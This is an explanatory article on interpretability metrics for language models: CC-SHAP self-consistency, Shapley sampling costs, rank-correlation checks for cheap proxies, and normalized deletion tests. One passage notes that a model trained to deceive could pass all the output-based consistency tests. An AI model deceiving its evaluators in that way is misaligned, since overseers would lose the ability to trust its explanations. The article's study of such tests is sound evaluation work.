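# Cheap proxies for expensive interpretability metrics, and when they preserve model rankings

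## What these metrics measure and where the cost comes from

Interpretability metrics measure how well an explanation accounts for a model's behavior. Some test whether a language model's explanation of its answer reflects what drove that answer. The more thorough tests run the model hundreds of times for a single output, so evaluators often replace the full measurement (the reference score) with one that needs less compute (a cheap proxy). For many purposes, the proxy is good enough if it preserves rankings, meaning that it orders models or outputs as the reference score would.

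*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight language model, was given a multiple-choice question from ECQA, a dataset of commonsense questions, and chose option D, "windy". The researchers estimated how much each word of the prompt had pushed the model towards that answer, and found that "sails" and "windy" had the most influence. They then had the model explain the answer five times, made the same estimate for each explanation, and scored how well it agreed with the first estimate on a scale from −1 to 1. Much the same words mattered in the best explanation, which reasoned that wind fills sails and scored 0.25. In the worst, which scored 0.08, the emphasis moved to "calm seas". Even the better score is low, and checking the answer alone would not distinguish the two explanations, because both defend the same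 answer.

### Attribution, faithfulness and self-consistency

The word-level estimates in this example are an attribution, a set of numbers that estimate how much each part of the input, or each internal component of the model, contributed to a given output. A positive number usually means the part or component made the output more likely, and a negative number that it made the output less likely.

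Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, would rely on reasoning the model never used. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation simplifies the model's computation and will misrepresent some cases.

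Self-consistency is a narrower property, the agreement between the inputs that drove an answer and those that drove its explanation. Admoni and colleagues measured this property. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) treat it as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model may draw on the same words for both outputs while processing them differently, and the two computations may not even share parameters. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) use a looser definition based on behavior, and results under one definition do not carry over to the other. They edit the question or the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes when it should.

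An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it, so an evaluator can only check whether the explanation reflects the decision. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) adds a further property for reasoning written before the answer, "causal" faithfulness, which requires the answer to depend on the reasoning.

No one can observe faithfulness directly. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that human raters cannot label explanations as faithful or unfaithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The correct answers to the test questions do not help either, since a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should expose the faulty basis for it. The performance of people who use the explanations is also not a measure of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random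 punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the right answers, even though the highlighting reveals nothing about how the model reached them.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. Sun (2026) observes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Their results can disagree widely. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran existing tests on Llama-2-7b with e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. Some researchers have built artificial tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate steps must have taken place, but Sun notes that this ground truth is tied to the particular task. The reference score is thus itself an indirect measure, and even a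 proxy that agrees with it perfectly inherits its flaws.

### Ways of computing an attribution

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that attribution methods for input parts and for internal components use much the same techniques. They differ mainly in how many times the model has to run.

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is an input part's contribution averaged over all the sets of other parts to which it could be added. This captures parts that matter only in combination, but an input of *p* parts has 2^*p* subsets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact computation is NP-hard in general, so no efficient general method is known. In practice, evaluators sample subsets. Parcalabescu and Frank's self-consistency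 score, CC-SHAP, compares the Shapley values behind an answer with those behind its explanation. They use 2*p* + 1 subsets, which for 100 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) is 201 instead of about 10^30.

Removal methods delete part of the input, or replace it with a neutral baseline such as a padding token, and run the model again. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes one part at a time. It can miss shared contributions, because if two sentences both contain the answer, removing only one may not change the output. LIME removes many random combinations of parts and fits a linear model to the results, with one coefficient for each part. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that deleting something as trivial as a comma can change a language model's output, and all removal methods are exposed to this problem.

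Gradient methods use calculus to find how strongly the output would respond to a very small change in each input part. They do this for all parts at once, without removing any. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, adds up the responses at several points on a path from the baseline to the real input.

Activation patching is the usual technique for internal components, which may be neurons, attention heads or whole layers. The evaluator runs the model on one input, replaces a single component's activation (its numerical output) with its value from another input, and measures the change in the model's output. Testing components one at a time takes at least one run each, whereas attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once.

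### What a model run costs

A forward pass is one run of the model, in which successive layers transform the input tokens to produce probabilities for the next token. Nearly all of the computation is multiplication by the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token (*CWM*, 2025), so a forward pass with *P* parameters and *T* tokens takes about 2*PT* operations. This estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) use it in *AttriBoT* to compare attribution methods.

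A backward pass computes gradients by working from the output back to the input, which takes about 4*PT* FLOPs in training. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* divides this into 2*PT* for parameter gradients and 2*PT* for activation gradients. Attribution to inputs or components needs only the activation gradients, so a forward and a backward pass together can take about 4*PT* FLOPs instead of 6*PT* if the software skips the parameter gradients. The backward pass also has to store or recompute intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory in a large model.

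The rule needs adjusting for long texts and for mixture-of-experts models. It leaves out the part of the attention mechanism whose compute grows with the square of the text's length. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that this part uses more compute than the rest only when the number of tokens exceeds eight times the model's internal width, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, *P* should be the number of active parameters, as *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains.

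A single forward pass takes little compute, but these metrics repeat it many times. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) expresses a faithfulness metric as a function of an input, an answer, an explanation and a model, and the compute multiplies across all four. The table below works through an invented example with an 8-billion-parameter model, a 100-token prompt, a 100-token explanation, and Shapley values sampled at 2*p* + 1 subsets.

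| What the evaluator computes | Forward passes | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, once | 1 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| An attribution for the answer | 201 | 3.2 × 10^14 |
| Attributions for the answer and one explanation | 402 | 9.6 × 10^14 |
| The same for 500 test items | 201,000 | 4.8 × 10^17 |
| The same for 10 models of this size | 2,010,000 | 4.8 × 10^18 |

Every figure in the last column would be 50 times larger with 400 billion active parameters instead of 8 billion. Doubling the prompt length to 200 tokens doubles both the number of passes and the length of each, so attributing the answer takes about four times as much compute. Scoring whole sentences or paragraphs instead of tokens, as Liu and colleagues do, requires fewer passes but gives a coarser result.

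Published experiments require computation of a similar order of magnitude. Parcalabescu and Frank report about 4 minutes per example for CC-SHAP. They tested 11 models on 5 tasks with 100 examples each, which would take about 367 hours at that rate with one explanation per example. Admoni and colleagues used LIME with 500 samples for each of six outputs per question (the answer and five explanations). For the 10,882 questions in ECQA, that is about 33 million runs of a single model.

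Operation counts are only a rough guide to running time. Admoni and colleagues also used a form of integrated gradients with 25 steps per output, which by the rule above should need a tenth to a seventh of the operations of their LIME setup, but they describe it as more computationally demanding than LIME. Memory may be part of the reason. An evaluator choosing between the two methods for speed would do well to time both on a few examples first.

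### Three rankings that a proxy may preserve

The finest-grained ranking orders input parts or components within one output. An evaluator looking for a mechanism, such as the attention heads that carry a piece of information or the paragraph an answer came from, needs the top of this list to be right. Liu and colleagues judge their approximations by whether they recover the few passages with unusually large effects. Errors in the order of the remaining passages matter much less.

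Ranking one model's outputs helps flag answers for review. If a reviewer has time to read 50 explanations out of 5,000, the proxy should pick out the 50 least self-consistent ones. Admoni and colleagues rank outputs on a smaller scale, picking the best and worst of five explanations for the same answer.

Model rankings help people choose between models and clear a model for use when the standard is relative, such as doing no worse than its predecessor. Clearing a model against a fixed pass mark also requires accurate scores, because a proxy can rank every model correctly and still score them all too high.

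A proxy that works at one level may fail at another. Suppose three outputs of model A have reference scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three outputs of model B have 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A proxy that is exact for B but adds 0.15 to every score for A keeps each model's outputs in the correct order, yet it gives A a higher average than B. Conversely, a proxy with large random errors may be useless for flagging single answers but still rank the models correctly, because the errors largely cancel when scores are averaged over several hundred items.

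However, the averages of different models can be close. In Admoni and colleagues' LIME results on ECQA, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.18 and the 3-billion-parameter one averaged 0.22. For the larger model, the worst of five explanations for the same question averaged 0.05 and the best averaged 0.32, a much wider gap. A small systematic error that would hardly affect the choice between those explanations could reverse the order of the two models.

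### Spearman and Kendall correlation

Two common statistics measure how well two rankings agree. Both range from −1 for exactly reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a reference score and a proxy rank four models as follows.

| Model | Reference score | Reference rank | Proxy score | Proxy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.55 | 2 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 | 1 |
| C | 0.20 | 3 | 0.35 | 3 |
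| D | 0.10 | 4 | 0.20 | 4 |

Spearman correlation uses the difference *d* between each item's two ranks. For *n* items without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). Here the differences are −1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Without ties, Kendall correlation, or Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs that two scores order the same way minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models form six pairs, and the two scores order every pair the same way except A and B, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau is easy to interpret because it can be converted to the share of pairs that the proxy orders correctly, which here is five in six.

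Spearman correlation penalizes large changes in rank more heavily than Kendall correlation does, because it squares them. If the proxy instead moved A from first place to last and left the others in order, half of the pairs would still agree, so Kendall correlation would be 0, while Spearman correlation would be −0.2. Neither statistic gives extra weight to the top of the list. If the proxy had swapped C and D instead of A and B, both correlations would be the same as in the table, but an evaluator using the proxy to choose the best model would have picked the right one.

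Some of the metrics themselves use rank correlation, which can be confused with the rank correlation used to test a proxy. The values of 0.25 and 0.08 in the "windy" example are Spearman correlations between the word ranking behind the answer and the word ranking behind an explanation. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) uses Kendall correlation to check whether a model names the same important features when the wording of the prompt changes. To test whether a proxy agrees with a reference score, an evaluator instead has to compute both scores on the same items and correlate the two resulting rankings.

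## Computing the expensive score: CC-SHAP step by step

Nearly all of the compute CC-SHAP requires goes to estimating the Shapley values behind the answer and the explanation, and the amount depends on how accurate the estimates need to be.

### The Shapley formula

For a prompt of *p* tokens, the Shapley value of token *j* is

φ(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

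where the sum runs over every subset *S* of the other tokens. The value function *v*(*S*) is the model's output, such as the probability of a particular next token, when the evaluator masks every token outside *S*. The second bracket is therefore what token *j* adds to the tokens in *S*. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings of the tokens in which exactly the tokens in *S* come before *j*.

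The formula uses the values of all 2^*p* subsets. A neural network's output for one subset cannot in general be worked out from its outputs for others, so the exact calculation takes 2^*p* model runs. A 20-token prompt would need about a million runs.

Three words are few enough to do by hand. Suppose a model answers "No" to the prompt "can penguins fly", with these invented probabilities:

| Words left unmasked | Probability of "No" |
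|---|---|
| none | 0.30 |
| can | 0.30 |
| penguins | 0.48 |
| fly | 0.36 |
| can, penguins | 0.48 |
| can, fly | 0.30 |
| penguins, fly | 0.90 |
| can, penguins, fly | 0.90 |

Adding "penguins" to an empty prompt raises the probability by 0.18 (weight 1/3). The increase is also 0.18 when the prompt already contains "can" (weight 1/6), 0.54 when it contains "fly" (weight 1/6), and 0.60 when it contains both (weight 1/3). The weighted sum is 0.38. The same calculation gives 0.23 for "fly" and −0.01 for "can".

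The three values add up to 0.60, the rise from the empty prompt to the full one. This property is called efficiency. Leave-one-out lacks it. Removing one word at a time gives 0.60 for "penguins", 0.42 for "fly" and 0 for "can", a total of 1.02, because it counts the joint effect of "penguins" and "fly" twice. Shapley values also give equal credit to tokens that contribute equally (symmetry) and none to a token that never changes the output (the null player property).

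### From Shapley values to a score

Parcalabescu and Frank estimate each token's Shapley value from their random sample of 2*p* + 1 subsets. The formula in their paper omits a factor of 1/*p*, which makes every value *p* times too large, but the error cancels in the next step.

That step divides each token's value by the sum of the absolute values of all the tokens, giving ratios between −1 and 1 that keep their original signs. Without it, the values for the answer and the explanation would not be comparable, because raw values depend on how probable each output was and on the extra text used to prompt the explanation.

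Each explanation token gets its own set of ratios over the prompt. CC-SHAP averages these sets to get one number per prompt token, then takes the cosine similarity between the answer's ratios and the explanation's averages. The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the model in the example explains its answer with the two tokens "Too heavy". The values of "can", "penguins" and "fly" are 0.12, 0.06 and −0.02 for "Too", and 0.00, −0.01 and 0.04 for "heavy".

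| Prompt word | Ratio for "No" | Ratio for "Too" | Ratio for "heavy" | Explanation average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| penguins | 0.61 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| fly | 0.37 | −0.10 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Multiplying the first and last columns row by row and adding the products gives 0.156. The lengths of the two vectors are 0.717 and 0.464, so the score is 0.156 / (0.717 × 0.464), or about 0.47. The model relied mostly on "penguins" for its answer but hardly used it for its explanation.

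The prompt had four times as much influence on "Too" as on "heavy", but both tokens count equally in the average. Averaging the raw values would have given a score of 0.38. An explanation token that barely depends on the prompt could distort the result, because dividing by a tiny total inflates its ratios. Parcalabescu and Frank added a check for such tokens and report that they are very rare.

### What the first study found

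The study tested 11 models: GPT-2 and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Falcon (7 and 40 billion). It used open models because CC-SHAP needs output probabilities, which commercial services often withhold. The tasks were e-SNLI, ComVE (identifying which of two statements defies common sense) and three reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, with 100 items each. Parcalabescu and Frank scored both explanations written after the answer (post-hoc) and chain-of-thought reasoning written before it. They also ran eight existing tests on the same items.

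Average scores were low. For post-hoc explanations, they ranged from −0.27 (the Llama 2 13B base model on causal judgement) to 0.26 (the Falcon 7B chat model on logical deduction). For chain-of-thought, they ranged from −0.37 to 0.35. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral mostly scored higher than their base versions. On e-SNLI, for example, Mistral's post-hoc average was −0.08 for the base model and 0.18 for the chat model. Falcon showed no such pattern.

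The highest chain-of-thought score was 0.35, for GPT-2 on ComVE, where its accuracy was 49% and guessing would give 50%. CC-SHAP therefore does not rank models by ability. However, the score still varied for GPT-2 where most of the other tests gave almost uniform results. Those tests edit the text and check whether the answer changes. GPT-2's answers rarely changed, so nearly all of its explanations passed a given test or nearly all failed it.

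CC-SHAP agreed most often with Counterfactual Edits, a test that inserts a word into the prompt and fails the explanation if the word changes the answer but the explanation does not mention it. Even so, the agreement was weak. The correlation between the two was at least 0.1 in 23 of the 55 combinations of model and task, and −0.1 or lower in 5. Only 9 reached 0.2, roughly where a correlation over 100 items becomes distinguishable from chance.

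Parcalabescu and Frank found no relationship between the score and model size, but say they could not exclude one. All of the 13-billion-parameter models were Llama 2 and all of the 40-billion-parameter models were Falcon, so the study could hardly have separated the effect of size from differences between model families. Researchers still use the score for comparisons in which the differences may be small. For instance, *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) applies it to models whose parameters have been compressed to lower precision.

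### Why its authors call it self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of the tests they ran, including their own, measures faithfulness, because none examines the process that produced the answer. The tests compare outputs or, in CC-SHAP's case, the influence of inputs on outputs. A model trained to deceive could stay consistent under all of them. A good result is also provisional, because an untried edit may still expose an inconsistency. Parcalabescu and Frank compare such testing to a police interrogation, which may take hours to catch a suspect in a contradiction. They suggest that a real faithfulness test would be more like a lie detector, reading internal signals that are hard to suppress.

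They do claim that CC-SHAP gets one step closer to the model's workings, because it traces which inputs mattered. This depends on their premise that a faithful explanation must draw on the same inputs as the answer, which is open to question. An explanation might reasonably discuss an option that the model rejected, and so depend on words that had little effect on the choice. A low score would then be a reason to examine the explanation more closely, but not proof that it is unfaithful.

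*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* tests this more directly, using pairs of explanations in which one is known to be unfaithful. The researchers edit the facts stored in a model so that two copies give the same answer for different reasons. For example, both copies answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one because it was edited to identify her as a researcher and the other because it was edited to identify her as a lawyer. A good metric should score the "researcher" explanation higher for the first copy. All seven metrics tested, including CC-SHAP, often failed to beat random guessing. Metrics with continuous scores separated the pairs better than pass-or-fail ones, which supports CC-SHAP's use of a continuous score.

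### The bill for a 100-token prompt

With 201 masked runs per output, CC-SHAP needs 402 runs for the answer and one explanation. A longer explanation makes each run longer but doesn't add runs, because one run over the masked prompt and the finished explanation can give the probabilities of all the explanation's tokens.

CC-SHAP does not need especially many runs. Token-level leave-one-out needs 101 runs per output, about half as many as CC-SHAP. The LIME setup that Admoni and colleagues chose as a lower-compute alternative to Shapley values needs 500. CC-SHAP needs more runs than LIME only when the prompt exceeds about 250 tokens.

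Parcalabescu and Frank report 4 minutes per example, which is much longer than these counts suggest. At that rate, the 428,000 explanations that Admoni and colleagues collected would take about 1,190 machine-days. Computing each answer's attribution once and reusing it for all five explanations would save about a quarter of that time, if prompts and explanations were similar in length.

Four minutes for 402 runs is 0.6 seconds per run. A processor that sustains 10^14 operations per second would need about 0.03 seconds to run a 7-billion-parameter model over 200 tokens, and 0.16 seconds for a 40-billion-parameter model. Arithmetic alone therefore does not explain the delay, and the paper gives no breakdown. The code may have run the masked prompts one at a time instead of in batches, or it may have repeated the masked runs for every explanation token, which would turn 201 runs into 20,100.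 Generating the explanation token by token also takes time.

The 4 minutes cannot be an average over the whole study either. At that rate, 100 examples would take 6.7 hours, but the fastest combinations of model and task took about 6 hours for all the tests together. The figure alone is therefore a poor reason to rule out Shapley values as too slow.

Attributing whole fields instead of tokens reduces the number of parts, but other settings can increase the number of model calls. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) computed Shapley values for language models that classified rows of financial data. One dataset had 21 features. They added the features one at a time in 4 random orders, filled in the missing ones with 5 sets of typical values, and averaged the results. They count 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 model calls per row, and estimate about 2,205 for Kernel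 SHAP, a common alternative. But they also say that each order takes about 2 × 21 evaluations, because the software goes through it forwards and backwards. That would bring the total to 840 calls, making the reduction from Kernel SHAP less than threefold instead of fivefold.

### What so few samples do to the estimate

Going through *p* tokens in a random order, forward and then backward, takes about 2*p* model runs. CC-SHAP's budget of 2*p* + 1 runs is therefore enough to observe each token's contribution in about two of the very many possible contexts.

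In the penguin example, a single order gives "penguins" a contribution of 0.18, 0.54 or 0.60, depending on which words came before it. Averaging an order with its reverse gives 0.36 or 0.39, close to the true 0.38. This works well because a token that comes early in one order comes late in the other. With 100 tokens, many more interactions are possible, so averaging just two orders leaves more error.

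Musco and Witter (2025), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, measured such errors on tabular data, using decision-tree models for which exact Shapley values are easy to compute. Their largest dataset had 101 features, close to the 100 tokens in the prompt. With 10 runs per feature, the basic version of Kernel SHAP had an average squared error of 0.12, as a fraction of the squared length of the true attribution vector. The optimized version in the widely used SHAP library had an error of 0.023.

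CC-SHAP's budget is only a fifth of that, lower than any they tested. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of runs, it would be about 0.6 for the basic method and 0.12 for the optimized one. This is a rough extrapolation from a different kind of model, and the true errors could be larger, because estimates become unstable when there are barely more observations than unknowns.

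These errors pull the score towards zero. If the errors in the answer's and the explanation's vectors are independent, they leave the products in the cosine formula unchanged on average but make both vectors longer. Squared errors of 0.25 in each would turn a true score of 0.50 into about 0.40. This can affect the ranking of models, because a model whose output changes more erratically when text is masked will have noisier attributions and a lower score, even if it is just as self-consistent as the others.

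Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the ComVE task three times with 7 models and found that CC-SHAP varied much less between runs than the other tests did. This suggests that averages over 100 items are stable, but single items could still have large errors, and repetition cannot reveal the bias towards zero because it affects every run. A better check is to recompute some attributions with new samples and larger sample sizes. A simple stability measure for such repeats, from *Shapley in Context* (2026), is the average distance between a part's rank in one run and its rank when all the runs are averaged.

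### Getting more from each run

Better sampling reduces the error without changing the quantity being estimated. Kernel SHAP uses the fact that the Shapley values also solve a regression problem. Each subset contributes one equation, which predicts the subset's output from the sum of its tokens' values, and the values must add up to the total effect of the prompt. Using all the subsets gives the exact values, and using a sample gives an estimate. Every run helps estimate all the tokens' values, so this takes fewer runs than estimating them one by one.

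The accuracy depends on which subsets are in the sample. Kernel SHAP favors very small and very large ones. For 100 tokens, about a fifth of its draws leave either one token unmasked or one token masked. Musco and Witter instead sample by leverage score, a standard measure of how much an equation matters to the solution of a regression. They prove that the leverage score of a subset of size *s* is 1 divided by the number of subsets of that size, so every size should be equally likely. The procedure, which they call Leverage SHAP, is simple:

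1. Draw a size between 1 and *p* − 1 at random, then a random subset of that size.
2. Run the model on that subset and on its complement, the tokens that it leaves out.
3. Repeat without reusing subsets until the budget runs out, then weight the results to correct for the sampling and solve the regression.

For a fixed accuracy, the number of runs only needs to grow in proportion to *p* log *p*, instead of 2^*p*. The guarantee is weaker when tokens interact strongly, because the error also depends on how poorly a sum of token values fits the model's outputs.

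Across eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimized Kernel SHAP on average. On the 101-feature dataset, with 10 runs per feature, the improvement was smaller, with error falling from 0.023 to 0.016. The basic method's error was 0.12, and most of the gain over it came from pairing each subset with its complement and avoiding repeats, which the optimized version already does. An evaluator who uses the standard library already has both techniques, and solving the regression adds negligible computation compared with running a language model.

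Caching stores the output for each subset so the model never processes the same one twice. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) notes that this leaves the estimator unchanged. Caching saves a great deal of computation when there are few parts. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) compares the exact Shapley calculation with and without a cache, as well as two methods that need less computation, leave-one-out and a sliding window. The sliding window method computes Shapley values among a few neighboring parts at a time and leaves everything outside the window in place.

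| Method | Runs for *n* parts | Runs for 10 parts | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, no cache | *n* × 2^*n* | 10,240 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley, cached | 2^*n* | 1,024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window of *w* parts | 2^*w* × (*n* − *w* + 1) | 64 (*w* = 3) | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | *n* + 1 | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |

With 100 tokens and a random sample of subsets, few subsets repeat, so a cache saves little computation. The sliding window may not save much on long prompts either, since 100 tokens and a window of 3 would take up to 784 runs. It also measures something different from the Shapley value, because it never removes distant parts of the prompt when measuring a token's contribution.

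Naudot and colleagues score text that the model generates with some randomness, so the same subset can produce different values on different runs, and the uncached calculation loses the efficiency property. Caching one value per subset restores the property but can make the model look more predictable than it is in use. Averaging several generations per subset reduces the noise but requires proportionally more compute. CC-SHAP avoids the problem by using the probabilities of a fixed output instead of generating a new one for each subset.

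They tested the methods on GPT-4.1 mini with prompts that listed a patient's symptoms, treating each symptom as one part. As the number of symptoms changed, the cached version stayed closest to the uncached Shapley values, leave-one-out fluctuated most, and a window of 3 fell in between. The experiment covered only one model and was mainly meant to illustrate the theory. They also warn that the amount of computation rises steeply for reasoning models, because every run that generates a new answer also generates the model's "thinking".

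## How much the expensive score depends on its own settings

More model runs reduce the sampling error in a reference score, but they don't remove the effect of the evaluator's choices in setting up the test, such as what to substitute for a removed word. If another reasonable choice would have ranked the models differently, neither good nor poor agreement between a proxy and the reference means much, because the result may hold for only one arbitrary version of the reference.

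### Deletion tests

Deletion tests are a common type of reference score. The evaluator removes parts of the input in the order the attribution ranks them, most important first, and records how far the model's output drops at each step. If the attribution is faithful, the output should drop sharply once the top-ranked parts are gone.

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop. For an input *x* with *N* parts, it is

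AOPC = (1/*N*) Σ [ *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without its first *i* parts) ]

where the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *N*, and *f* is the model's output, usually the probability of its original answer. Researchers call this average comprehensiveness when the most important parts go first, and a higher value is better. They call it sufficiency when the least important parts go first. A lower value is then better, because the parts that stay longest should be enough to support the answer. Simpler versions of both tests remove or keep one fixed set, such as the top 20% of the words.

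### Each model has its own limits

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) shows that a perfect attribution does not get the same AOPC on every model. The paper compares two linear models with four features, all present. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. These weights are the features' true contributions, so ranking the features by weight is perfectly faithful for both models. But comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mainly on one feature and loses most of its output when that feature is removed.

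The score also depends on how features interact. If either of two features is enough to support an answer, removing the first has no effect, so even the best possible ranking gets a low score. If the answer needs both, removing either one destroys it, and the score is high.

Normalized AOPC corrects for this by placing each score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the features could produce for that model and input:

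normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The paper's equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator. This appears to be a misprint, because the accompanying algorithm subtracts the lowest.

Two of the paper's toy models show that raw and normalized scores can disagree. Model A is the first linear model above. Model B outputs 0.7 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, plus 0.3 if feature 3 or feature 4 is present. With all four features present, both models output 1. Suppose an attribution method ranks A's features 1, 2, 4, 3, when the correct order is 4, 2, 1, 3. It ranks B's features 1, 2, 3, 4, and no other order scores higher.

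| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop after removing one feature | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| After two | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| After three | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| After four | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw comprehensiveness | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Lowest and highest possible | 0.50 and 0.75 | 0.325 and 0.60 |
| Normalized comprehensiveness | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The raw score puts A ahead, although its attribution has the most important feature in third place and B's attribution could not be improved.

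### What normalization changed in practice

Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve small language models (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, each trained to classify text from one of five datasets). On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first model but poor for the second.

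Normalization changed the order of some models. With DecompX, an attribution method for transformers, one model had higher raw comprehensiveness than another on the short Yelp reviews (0.61 vs. 0.51) but lower normalized comprehensiveness (0.69 vs. 0.84). For longer texts, the table below gives the Kendall correlation between the raw and normalized rankings, first for models and then for attribution methods.

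| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization hardly changed the order of attribution methods within a model, so raw scores are probably adequate for choosing between methods. It changed the order of models more, and a correlation of 0.43 means that it reversed more than a quarter of the pairs. But on the first three datasets, which all concern sentiment, the comprehensiveness ranking of models stayed nearly the same. The lowest correlation, 0.25 for AG-News, comes from only three models, where a single swap between neighbors lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

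Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compare raw AOPC scores across models, and they argue that these studies' conclusions may need re-examining. Even after normalization, DecompX scored 0.75 for one model and 0.44 for another on longer Yelp reviews. The researchers suspect that the second model processes text in ways that break the simplifying assumptions behind most attribution methods, but did not test this.

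### The cost of finding the limits

Raw AOPC takes about *N* model runs for an input of *N* words. Finding the exact limits by trying every ordering takes *N*! runs by the paper's count, or about 479 million for 12 words. Caching reduces this to 2^*N* runs, or 4,096 for 12 words, because the output does not depend on the order in which the words were removed.

For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orderings one word at a time and keeps only the *B* best partial orderings at each step. This takes about *BN*² runs. A beam of 5 was enough for most datasets, but AG-News needed 1,000, possibly because some of its words matter only in combination.

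With a beam size of 5 and a 100-token input, the search takes 50,000 runs, about 250 times as many as CC-SHAP's sampled Shapley attribution of one output. The search took around a minute on one A100 processor for a 110-million-parameter model. If time grows in proportion to model size, an 8-billion-parameter model would need over an hour per item. The limits depend on the model and the input, not on the attribution method, so one search per item is enough for testing any number of methods.

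### What replaces a removed part

The choice of baseline can also determine which attribution method scores best on a deletion test. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 images. The baselines that replaced the most important pixels were random noise, a single color value, local averages, shuffled pixels and filtered versions of the image. The ranking of the methods changed substantially between baselines.

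Picard and colleagues prove that the problem also affects linear models, so it does not come from the complexity of neural networks. Suppose a linear model multiplies feature 1 by 2 and feature 2 by 0.5, and an input has the values 0.1 and 1. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by 0.2 for feature 1 and 0.5 for feature 2, so feature 2 matters more. Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 instead changes the output by 1.0 and 0.25 on average, which reverses the order. In general, the zero baseline favors methods that multiply each weight by the feature's value, including integrated gradients and leave-one-out, while the noise baseline favors methods that use the weight alone.

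A proxy that uses the same baseline as the reference score may agree with it partly because both measure the effect of that baseline, which can make the proxy look more reliable than it is.

A stable ranking doesn't prove that a test is good either. Picard and colleagues also ran an insertion test, which starts from an image made entirely of the baseline and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings changed much less, but 80% of its score came from images very unlike the model's training data, so the stability may reflect how quickly each method restores a recognizable image. None of the standard baselines removed information well while keeping the image realistic. Picard and colleagues designed a baseline that improves on this trade-off by generating an image that activates none of the features in the model's second-to-last layer.

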